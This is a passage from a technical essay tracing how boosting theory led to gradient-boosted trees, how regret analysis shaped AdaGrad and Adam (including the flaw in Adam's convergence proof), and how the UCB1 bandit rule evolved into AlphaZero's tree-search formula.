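In *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000), Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that the exponential loss closely resembles the loss of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities. AdaBoost's output f can therefore be converted to a probability, e^f/(e^f + e^(−f)). They also proposed minimizing the logistic loss directly. The choice of loss matters for mislabeled data. Under the exponential loss, an example with y·f(x) = −5 gets a weight proportional to e⁵, about 148. In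 the logistic version that Schapire describes, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))), which never exceeds 1.

Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) extended the idea to any differentiable loss, including losses for predicting numbers. Breiman and others published related work around the same time. The method, gradient boosting, computes the slope of the loss with respect to the current prediction for each example. It then fits a small regression tree to the negative of these slopes and adds a fraction of the tree to the running sum. For squared error, the negative slope is the residual, the true value minus the current prediction, so each tree predicts the error left by the earlier trees.

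XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, made two kinds of additions. One was mathematical. XGBoost uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and it penalizes trees for having many leaves or large leaf values. If G is the sum of the slopes for the examples in a leaf and H the sum of the curvatures, the best value for the leaf is

w = −G/(H + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a leaf with residuals of 20, 30 and 40, plain gradient boosting with squared error would predict their mean, 30. With λ = 1, XGBoost predicts 90/4 = 22.5. The same quantities score every possible split, so the penalty also shapes the tree. The other additions were engineering: approximate search for split points, a default direction for missing values, and data layouts that let many processor cores work at once and handle data too large for memory.

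Gradient boosting retains a form of the weak-learning condition, since it keeps reducing the loss as long as each tree correlates a little with the negative slopes of the loss. For AdaBoost, that correlation is exactly twice the edge γ, so an edge of 0.1 is a correlation of 0.2. The practice of adding simple trees one after another, each concentrating on the current errors, also comes from boosting.

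AdaBoost's guarantees mostly do not carry over to XGBoost. The bound exp(−2Σγₜ²) depends on AdaBoost's choice of αₜ and on the exponential loss, while XGBoost shrinks its trees, penalizes them and usually minimizes a different loss. The bound's γₜ measures how much better each weak learner does than a coin flip, which doesn't apply to a problem like predicting prices. The 1998 margin theorem covers any weighted vote of two-valued classifiers, whatever algorithm produced it, but XGBoost's trees output numbers. Engineers decide how many trees to use by watching the error on held-out data. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to reason about tables, stops adding trees to XGBoost after 300 rounds without improvement.

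### Where boosted trees stand now

Gradient-boosted trees became the default for tabular data, such as credit records or hospital measurements, and stayed so for many years. XGBoost's main competitors, LightGBM and CatBoost, use the same basic method. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested how well gradient-boosted trees still compared with other models. They ran 16 models on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 candidates, and set up a public ranking with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons.

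CatBoost came first when each model used its single best settings. When each model averaged several of its tuned versions, the top three were LightGBM and two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFNv2 beat all of them. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes a whole new training table as input and predicts further rows without changing its weights.

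Foundation models took the lead on the full benchmark in late 2025 with TabPFN-2.5, a successor to TabPFNv2 that handles tables of up to 100,000 rows. The May report on Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model trained entirely on artificial tables, gave it an 80% win rate against tuned and averaged versions of the three tree libraries. The September report on Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) put the next version much further ahead:

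| Method | Elo | Seconds to fit 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1352 | 693 | 1.69 |

A 462-point lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. New competitors have appeared since, including the three models of the *Seldon TFM family* (2026) in November.

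TabArena's data sets are fairly small, and their training and test rows are random samples of the same data. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues assembled 142 data sets that include larger tables and harder splits. Foundation models led or were competitive on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training set, such as a different hospital. Foundation models also seemed to struggle with temporal data and tables with many columns, but mainly because those data sets were often large.

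The evidence on very large tables conflicts. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3 outperformed trees tuned for eight hours on 13 data sets with 100,000 to a million rows and at most 200 columns. But on the 22 data sets in *Beyond IID* with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 did much worse than the conventional models. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap, though tuned neural networks still lead on the large, grouped and temporal sets. So even where foundation models lose, trees are not clearly the most accurate method.

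The remaining reasons to prefer trees are mostly practical. A single tuned CatBoost model predicts 1,000 rows in 0.04 seconds, about a tenth of the time TabPFN-3.5 needs on a powerful graphics processor. TabPFN-3.5's weights are free for research and evaluation, but production use requires a commercial license. Erickson and colleagues think practitioners stayed with trees mainly because tree libraries were better written and maintained than the neural alternatives. Some organizations also face regulators who expect a familiar type of model. For them, and for users who need fast answers on ordinary processors, Prior Labs offers a tool that trains a tree ensemble to imitate TabPFN-3 on a given data set.

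## How much of the Adam optimizer comes from regret analysis?

Adam is the most widely used algorithm for training neural networks, including large language models. The paper that introduced it had nearly 250,000 citations by July 2026, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). Like AdaBoost, Adam has roots in online learning. In 2010 two groups of researchers minimized a bound on regret and found that each weight in a model should have its own step size, which shrinks as that weight's squared gradients add up. Adam uses this rule with changes that came from experience with neural networks, and those changes invalidated the bound.

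### Online convex optimization

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope by a distance equal to the slope times a step size. Engineers compute each gradient from a small batch of examples because using all the data for every step would take too long.

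In *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, Zinkevich (2003) studied a more general problem. In each round, a learner picks a point from a convex region, such as a box, and then sees a convex loss function. A function is convex if its graph never falls below any of its tangents, as with a bowl or a straight line. One application was a factory that must decide what to make before it knows what the products will be worth. In machine learning, the learner picks the model's weights, and each round's loss comes from a new batch of data.

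Zinkevich's learner uses gradient descent and, if a step leaves the region, returns to the nearest point inside. Its regret is measured against x*, the best fixed point in hindsight. Let gₜ be the gradient at the learner's point xₜ, and η the step size. Each step changes the squared distance to x* as follows:

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x*‖² − 2η gₜ·(xₜ − x*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Because the loss is convex, fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x*) is at most gₜ·(xₜ − x*). Adding up all T rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last, which leaves

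regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2)·Σₜ‖gₜ‖²,

where D is the largest distance between two points in the region. The first term is large when the steps are too short to reach x* quickly, and the second is large when they are long enough to overshoot. The best compromise is η = D/√(Σₜ‖gₜ‖²), which gives a regret of at most D√(Σₜ‖gₜ‖²). If no gradient is longer than G, this is at most GD√T, so the regret per round falls toward zero whatever the losses are.

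That choice of η requires knowing the gradients in advance. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses step sizes of D/(G√t) instead and proves a regret of at most 1.5·GD√T. The same cancellation works when the step size changes from round to round, but only if it never increases.

### AdaGrad

Gradient descent uses a single step size for all weights. Streeter and McMahan's *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) explains why this is a problem for a search engine that predicts clicks on ads. The weight for a rare query needs large steps, or it will hardly move from zero, but large steps make the weight for a popular query swing wildly.

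Their remedy comes from the bound. If the region is a box, the regret is at most the sum of the regrets for the individual weights, so each weight can have its own copy of gradient descent and its own best step size. Future gradients are unknown, so each copy uses the ones it has seen:

step size for a weight in round t = η/√(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²),

where the g's are that weight's own gradients. With η equal to the width of the box divided by √2, the resulting bound is only √2 times larger than the bound for the best fixed step size chosen in hindsight. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, found the same rule independently and named it AdaGrad. They note that the square root is a consequence of their analysis, and that AROW, a similar earlier method, does not have it.

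Suppose one word appears in every document and another in one document out of every 100. Suppose also that a word's weight has a gradient of size 1 whenever the word appears. With η = 0.1, gradient descent with step sizes of η/√t uses a step of 0.001 for both weights at round 10,000. AdaGrad uses 0.001 for the common word and 0.01 for the rare one. Over its 100 appearances, the rare word's weight can move at most 0.19 in total under gradient descent and 1.86 under AdaGrad. If that weight starts at 0 and should be 1, gradient descent cannot get it there in 10,000 rounds. Making η ten times larger would fix this, but the common word's weight would also move ten times as far in every round.

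The advantage of separate step sizes grows with the number of rare features. McMahan and Streeter (2010), in *Adaptive Bound Optimization for Online Convex Optimization*, considered n features, the i-th appearing with probability 1/i^a, a pattern typical of words in text. With 10,000 features and a = 1.5, the bound for gradient descent is of order 100√T and the adaptive bound is of order 10√T. Streeter and McMahan also showed that the actual regret can differ, as well as the bounds. On some families of problems, gradient descent with any single non-increasing sequence of step sizes has regret of order at least T^(2/3), while separate step sizes keep it to order √T.

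Theory clearly inspired AdaGrad, since the regret analysis came first and determined the formula. The analysis also guarantees a regret bound on convex problems such as predicting clicks with logistic regression, if each weight stays within a fixed range.

### RMSProp and Adam

Neural network losses are not convex. On a convex loss, the midpoint between two equally good points is never worse than either. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so the loss stays the same. Halfway between the two sets of weights, both units are identical, and the network usually does worse.

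AdaGrad also slows down too much on neural networks. Its sum of squared gradients only grows, so after a million rounds, a weight whose gradients always have size 1 takes steps a thousand times shorter than its first. This suits problems where the learner should converge, but a network's gradients keep changing as its weights move, so old gradients become irrelevant.

RMSProp, from a 2012 online course by Geoffrey Hinton, replaces the sum with a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients. It came without a proof. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined this average with momentum, a moving average of the gradients themselves:

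m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − α·m/(√v + ε).

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v reflects roughly the last thousand gradients. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Without this correction, the first step would be about three times too long. Multiplying all the gradients by 1,000 makes almost no difference to the steps, because m and √v grow by the same factor. Steps are rarely longer than about α, so engineers can often guess a good α in advance.

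Kingma and Ba's paper includes a theorem that Adam's regret is at most of order √T, comparable to the best known results. The theorem assumes convex losses, bounded gradients, a step size that shrinks as 1/√t and a β₁ that decays toward zero, but the algorithm they recommended keeps the step size and β₁ constant. They said that their analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, where they relied on experiments.

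On one convex problem, classifying movie reviews by which of 10,000 words they contained, Adam converged as fast as AdaGrad. Both converged much faster than gradient descent with momentum, as the theory of sparse features predicts.

### The error in the proof

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that the theorem was false. In their simplest counterexample, the learner sets a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx every third round, for some constant C above 2, and −x in the other two. Over three rounds the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is −1 and the worst is +1.

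Take C = 3, no momentum, and β₂ = 0.1. Once the moving average has settled into a cycle, Adam's moves are as follows:

| Round in cycle | Gradient | √v | Adam's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05α |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76α |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97α |

Adam moves 0.68α to the right in every cycle and ends up at +1, the worst point. Plain gradient descent would move left. The large gradient contains the important information, but Adam divides it by a large √v, and its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive.

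A β₂ of 0.1 is far below anything engineers use, but Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists for every constant β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings. They also ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a loss with slope 1,010 once in every 101 rounds and slope −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to +1.

Kingma and Ba's proof relied on the cancellation in Zinkevich's argument, which requires that step sizes never increase. AdaGrad meets this condition because its sum of squared gradients cannot shrink. In Adam, v can fall, so the effective step size can rise. In the table, it nearly triples between the first and third rounds.

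AMSGrad, the fix that Reddi and colleagues proposed, divides by the largest √v so far. In the example, √v would stay at 2.86, the moves would be −1.05α, +0.35α and +0.35α, and x would drift left as it should. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found an error in AMSGrad's proof too, which treated changing values of β₁ as equal, and offered several corrections. The proof also required β₁ to decay, which engineers do not do in practice. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) removed that requirement for convex losses.

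The evidence for AMSGrad's practical value is limited. In tests by Reddi and colleagues, it matched or beat Adam on logistic regression and two small image-classifying networks. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used. AMSGrad fixes a failure that engineers seldom encounter, and its regret bound does not cover neural networks either.

Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the counterexample to every choice of β₁ and β₂ below 1, using slopes of size at most 3. AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at every step and is now common for language models, also fails on it. The large slope is only slightly above 2, so the two small slopes nearly cancel it. When β₂ is close to 1, the excess over 2 has to be tiny, and so does the regret per round, even though Adam still fails to find the best point.

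### When unmodified Adam converges

GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which fall within the range of the 2018 counterexamples. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explained why training works anyway. Reddi and colleagues fixed β₁ and β₂ first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune β₁ and β₂ for it.

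Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the problem is fixed before β₁ and β₂ are chosen, Adam converges when β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ < √β₂. The loss need not be convex, but it must be smooth, meaning that its slope cannot change too abruptly, and the gradients of single batches must not be too large compared with the gradient on all the data. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems of the same kind. Their experiments with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two image data sets agreed with this. The training loss was low for nearly every β₁ when β₂ was large, but about 1.4 times higher when both were small.

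The threshold depends on the problem and falls as batches get larger. In an extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore advise raising β₂ when batches are small. This advice is useful, but the theorem does not guarantee that a particular training run will converge, because nobody knows the constants for a large language model, so we can't tell whether 0.95 is high enough.

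The conclusion is also weaker than a regret bound. Adam approaches a critical point, where the overall slope is zero, or only reaches the neighborhood of one if the gradients differ between batches. A critical point can be far from the best solution. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam, AMSGrad and plain gradient descent fail to reach the best possible weights when training a common type of network.

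*The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) treats Adam as an online learner that chooses each change to the weights, instead of the weights themselves. This learner's losses are linear, and therefore convex, even when the network's loss is not convex. Older rounds count for less, which fits Adam's moving averages. A bound on this discounted regret guarantees that training approaches a point where the slope is nearly zero. This regret analysis suits Adam, but it came more than a decade after the algorithm and serves as justification.

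### Shampoo, schedule-free methods and Muon

Duchi and colleagues also derived a stronger form of AdaGrad, which tracks how the gradients of different weights vary together. They called it impractical for large models. A layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and AdaGrad's co-inventor Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, approximates this matrix with two much smaller ones. If G is the layer's gradient, arranged as a matrix, then L adds up GGᵀ over the rounds, R adds up GᵀG, and the update is

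L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4).

For the same layer, L and R have a million entries each. The method came with a regret bound for convex losses.

Schedule-free methods address a different gap between theory and practice. Engineers usually lower the step size on a schedule they must set before training starts. In theory for convex losses, averaging all the points visited often gives the same benefit, but plain averaging tends to work worse than a schedule on real networks. In 2024 Aaron Defazio and colleagues developed a theory that connects schedules with averaging, and derived a schedule-free method from it. The method updates one set of weights with gradient steps, keeps a running average of them as a second set, and computes gradients at a mixture of the two. The theorem again concerns convex losses, so it motivates the method for neural networks but doesn't guarantee that it works on them.

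Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, came out of attempts to train small language models faster. It treats a layer's momentum as a matrix and rescales it so that the update is about equally large in every direction, whereas the raw momentum would be large in only a few. Shampoo does the same if L and R contain only the current gradient, so Muon has a predecessor that came from regret analysis, but Muon's own convergence proofs came after the algorithm. On a single weight, Muon reduces to the sign of the momentum. In Heilman and Mohanty's example, that sign is positive once and negative twice in each cycle, so Muon also moves toward the wrong end.

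The AlgoPerf benchmark compares such methods by how quickly they train a set of fixed networks to a target on the same hardware. A score of 1 means a method was the fastest on every task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that in the first competition, Shampoo won the track that allowed some tuning for each task, with a score of 0.78. A schedule-free version of AdamW scored 0.71, and the baseline, a variant of Adam, scored 0.57. The schedule-free method won the track that allowed no tuning.

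*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) repeated the no-tuning track with nine tasks and 13 entries, none of them Shampoo. An updated schedule-free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-place entry's settings made it effectively ordinary AdamW, so good tuning was worth nearly as much as a new algorithm. Muon came sixth, but it came first when the targets were made 12% easier, which suggests that it had often narrowly missed the original ones. Its steps were efficient, but each took longer to compute.

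These tasks are small compared with training a frontier model, where Muon has had more success than its rank would lead us to expect. In 2025 Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, with a version of Muon, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5. Training at Moonshot's scale was unstable until the company added a rule that shrinks certain weights when the model's attention scores grow too large. Moonshot arrived at that rule by watching training runs, which is also how RMSProp's moving average came about.

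## How did confidence bounds for bandit problems become AlphaZero's search rule?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, looks ahead by simulating possible continuations of the game. It chooses which move to simulate next with a formula adapted from UCB1, a bandit rule with a proven regret bound. Between 2002 and 2017, researchers extended the rule from single bandit problems to game trees, added a neural network's predictions, and changed the exploration term, producing a formula that no theorem covers.

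### A bonus for uncertainty

A learner that always plays the arm with the best average reward so far can miss a good arm that happened to give low rewards at first. The UCB1 (upper confidence bound) algorithm avoids this by adding a bonus to each arm's average, with a larger bonus for arms the learner has seldom tried.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If s independent payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their average falls short of the true mean by u or more with probability at most e^(−2su²). Setting u = √(2·ln(t)/s) makes this probability t^(−4), which soon becomes tiny as the total number of plays t grows. UCB1, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analyzed in 2002, plays the arm with the highest value of

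average payoff + √(2·ln(t)/s),

where s is the number of times the learner has played that arm.

Suppose a learner has played arm A 80 times, with an average payoff of 0.60, and arm B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. After 100 plays, 2·ln(t) is 9.21. Arm A scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and arm B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so UCB1 plays B. If B's average stayed at 0.50, UCB1 would keep playing B until it had 49 plays, then go back to A.

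This limits how often the learner plays a worse arm. As long as each arm's average is within its bonus of the true mean, UCB1 plays an arm whose mean is Δ below the best only while twice that arm's bonus is at least Δ. The bonus becomes too small after about 8·ln(n)/Δ² plays of the arm, where n is the length of the run. Each of those plays loses Δ on average, so the regret from that arm is at most about 8·ln(n)/Δ. With true means of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 737 for 10,000 plays, which is not useful because alternating between the arms would lose only 500. For a million plays the bound is 1,105, while alternating would lose 50,000.

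Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem in a broad class, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any power of n. In the long run, such a rule must play each worse arm at least about ln(n)/KL(p‖p*) times, where p and p* are the payoff distributions of that arm and the best one. If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise, the divergence is 0.0204, so the rule must play the worse arm at least about 49·ln(n) times. UCB1's upper bound of 800·ln(n) plays grows at the same rate but is about 16 times as large.

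### A bandit at every position

Chess programs traditionally search several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) explains why this failed in Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess, and the best known evaluation functions judged positions no better than a beginner would. Some programs instead played many random games from a position and averaged the results. But random play spends much of the computation on bad moves, and the average can differ greatly from the result of good play.

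Concentrating the simulations on promising moves greatly reduces the work of searching. Ruling out half the moves at every step would cut the work of a search 20 moves deep by a factor of about a million. But a move may look bad only because the program has tried it too few times, and UCB1 addresses this problem.

Hyeong Soo Chang, Michael Fu, Jiaqiao Hu and Steven Marcus used confidence bounds this way in an algorithm for Markov decision processes that they developed in 2002 and published in 2005. At each state the algorithm chose actions by their upper confidence bounds and estimated the value of each next state by calling itself. Rémi Coulom introduced the term "Monte Carlo tree search" for the method in his Go program Crazy Stone. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Fu (2018) points out that Coulom acknowledged that the earlier algorithm was similar to his own.

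*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT (UCB applied to trees), the version that spread. Chang and colleagues' algorithm discarded its estimates after using them, but UCT stores them in a tree and improves them whenever it returns to the same position. Each simulation starts at the current position and chooses moves by UCB1, treating every position in the tree as a separate bandit whose arms are the legal moves. Once a simulation leaves the tree, the program finishes the game with moves chosen at random or by simple rules. It then adds a new position to the tree and updates the average results along the path it took.

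In these bandits, a move's expected payoff changes during the search. Suppose one of Black's moves allows White two replies, one strong and one weak. Early simulations try both, and Black wins about half of them. As the bandit at White's position chooses the strong reply more often, Black's win rate falls, although Black's move has not changed. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent payoffs with a fixed mean, so it no longer justifies the bonus.

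Kocsis and Szepesvári handled drift by working upward from the end of the game. Just above the final outcomes, payoffs do not drift, so the ordinary analysis holds. They argued that if the averages at one level settle quickly enough, so do the averages one level up, provided the bonus is multiplied by a suitable constant. Their main theorem covers decision problems with D steps and rewards between 0 and 1. If the bonus is multiplied by D, the probability of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero at a polynomial rate as the number of simulations n grows, and the bias of the value estimate shrinks like log(n)/n. The paper omitted most of the proofs for lack of space.

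They tested UCT on random game trees in which each move had a hidden value and the sum of the values decided the winner. Some trees had two moves per turn and 20 turns, and others had eight moves per turn and eight turns. On both, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move was about the same as the number of positions needed by alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess. That number grew like the square root of the tree's size. Plain random simulation kept choosing wrong moves at a significant rate. But these experiments used a bonus that shrank with depth, which the theorem did not cover. UCT also did well on a sailing problem that they said lay outside their theory.

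### Computer Go

Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* presented MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. Gelly, Kocsis, Szepesvári and colleagues report that the strongest programs before Monte Carlo methods ranked at about 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By 2012 the best tree-search program ranked at 4 dan, nine ranks higher and within the top 5% of the server's ranked human players. MoGo beat a professional in a fast game on the small 9×9 board in 2007. In 2008 it beat another professional on the full board after receiving a nine-stone head start.

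MoGo's later strength depended heavily on additions that had no theoretical guarantees. One was rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the player makes it at any later point. A move tried immediately in only one simulation may appear at some point in nine, so RAVE gives a much quicker but less reliable estimate. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that MoGo, with two such extensions, became the first program to reach master level on the 9×9 board.

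Once MoGo used RAVE, it played best with an exploration constant of zero, which removes the confidence bonus. Gelly and colleagues suggest that RAVE keeps updating the estimates for moves the program has not tried directly, so trying them just to learn about them gains little. Most positions in a large tree also receive only a few visits, so the long-run guarantee hardly matters. The bonus had helped make tree search successful in Go, but RAVE, a rule of thumb, could replace it there.

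### AlphaGo's formula

A strong Go player favors some of the 200 possible moves from the start. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, asked how a bandit algorithm could use such prior judgments, with computer Go as a motivating example. His algorithm, PUCB ("predictor + UCB"), takes weights for the arms that sum to one and, at step t, subtracts a penalty of about (2/M)·√(ln(t)/t) from the score of an arm with weight M.

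PUCB's regret over n plays is at most (17/M*)·√(n·ln n), where M* is the weight the predictor gives the best arm. UCB1's worst-case regret with K arms is of order √(K·n·ln n). Ignoring constants, PUCB's bound is better for 200 moves if the predictor gives the best move more than about 7% of the weight. But the constant makes the bound useless on short runs. For 1,600 plays, the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero later used per move in training, the bound is at least 1,847, although regret cannot exceed 1,600. The proof also covers only a single bandit with fixed payoffs, not a tree.

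DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the rule that it uses at each position during a simulation. It picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n).

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through this move.
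- P is the prior, the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search.
- N is the number of times earlier simulations have chosen a move from this position.
- n is the number of times they have chosen this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all use a rule of this form. Suppose earlier simulations have made 100 choices at a position, and c = 1. Move A has P = 0.60, n = 70 and Q = 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.60·10/71 = 0.63. Move B has P = 0.05, n = 4 and Q = 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.05·10/5 = 0.60, and the program simulates A again. UCB1 would choose B by a wide margin because B has been tried only four times. If the network had given B a prior of 0.20, this rule would also choose B.

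AlphaGo Zero uses its network's estimate of who will win instead of random playouts. After each search, it picks a move according to how often the simulations chose each move. The network then trains to predict those choices and the winner of the game, which improves the guidance for later searches.

The bonus differs from UCB1's in ways the prior does not require. It grows as √N instead of √(log N), and it shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that the AlphaGo team presented the rule as a variant of Rosin's but never published a complete proof, and that most researchers assume the team found it by experiment.

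AlphaZero's search rule has worse regret than UCB1 even on an ordinary bandit. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, work through a case with two slot machines and a uniform prior. After N plays, the worse machine has received a share proportional to 1/√N, so the number of bad plays grows like √N, much faster than the logarithmic growth that Lai and Robbins showed to be achievable. This may matter little in a game, because a losing simulation uses only computing time, and regret does not directly measure the quality of the move the program finally makes.

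Silver and colleagues also measured how much strength the search added. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its neural network alone, playing the move with the highest prior, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The comparison shows that search added a great deal of strength, but not that this search rule was better than another. It also understates the role of search, since the network had learned from millions of games played using search.

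### A chain that defeats the search

The consistency theorem for UCT guarantees that the program will eventually choose the right move, but it doesn't bound how long this can take. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a simple problem on which UCT takes extremely long. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule.

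The problem is a chain of 20 decisions, each between stopping and continuing. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 with each step, to zero at the last decision. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1. The best plan is therefore to continue every time, but until the search has reached the end once, each further step appears to reduce the reward.

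Take the first simulation that reaches the end. At every decision it must have preferred continuing, although stopping there had paid at least 1/20 more than continuing had ever paid on average. The bonus for continuing must have made up the difference. If the search has visited this decision M times and the next one m times, and c·P is 2, the bonus for continuing is 2·√M/(1 + m). This must be at least 1/20, so

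M ≥ ((m + 1)/40)².

Each decision therefore needs roughly the square of the next one's visits, divided by 1,600. Near the end of the chain, this formula gives too low a number, because stopping gets at least as many visits as continuing, and the counts roughly double at each step back. The last decision needs 2 earlier visits, and the ones before it need 6, 14 and 31. Ten decisions before the last, the count is about 58,000, and from there the squaring formula applies. The next three steps back need about 2.2 million, 3 billion and 6 quadrillion visits. The first decision needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations. Checking every path through a full tree with 20 two-way choices would take about a million simulations.

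UCT eventually does even worse. Its logarithmic bonus replaces the squaring with an exponential, so the number of simulations grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the chain. Coquelin and Munos explain that the bonus is too small to give a true upper bound on a position's value while the averages for the positions below it are still changing.

Their safer rule uses much larger bonuses near the root of the tree. As a result, it samples the first moves almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one branch contains only wins and the other only losses. This is a trade-off, because UCT's reliance on early averages also makes it fast on easy problems.

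The lower bound for AlphaZero's rule assumes that both moves have equal priors, that the averages use only actual payoffs instead of a network's estimates, and that the search keeps returning to finished games. A real program can avoid these assumptions. Orseau and Munos note that the bound would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished game, though an endless tree would bring the problem back. A network that correctly estimated the value of continuing would also help, while one that gave continuing a low prior would make the problem worse.

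Gelly and colleagues similarly concluded from earlier theory that UCT should work best when the outcomes within a large branch resemble each other, so that a shallow search gives a fair idea of what a deeper one will find. The chain violates this condition by design. AlphaGo's success suggests that Go positions, as judged by a good network, usually satisfy the condition well enough, but no one has proved that they do.

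### A repaired proof for a different bonus

Even the original consistency proof had a gap. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found that it relied on a lemma about conditionally independent quantities, which the quantities in the tree were not. The proof also needed large deviations of the regret at each position from its average to become exponentially unlikely. Other researchers had already shown that, for UCB, they become unlikely only at a polynomial rate, even on an ordinary bandit.

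Shah and colleagues proved a version that needs only polynomial rates. It replaces the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t counts visits to the position and s counts tries of the move. After n simulations, the error is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and a fraction of the error in the estimates used at the edge of the tree. They remark that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, proportional to t^(1/2)/s, is qualitatively similar to theirs.

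The similarity is limited. At a position with 1,600 visits, and leaving out the constants and the prior, the bonuses are as follows:

| Bonus | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT, √(ln(t)/s) | 2.72 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Shah and colleagues, t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) | 6.32 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| AlphaGo Zero, t^(1/2)/s | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

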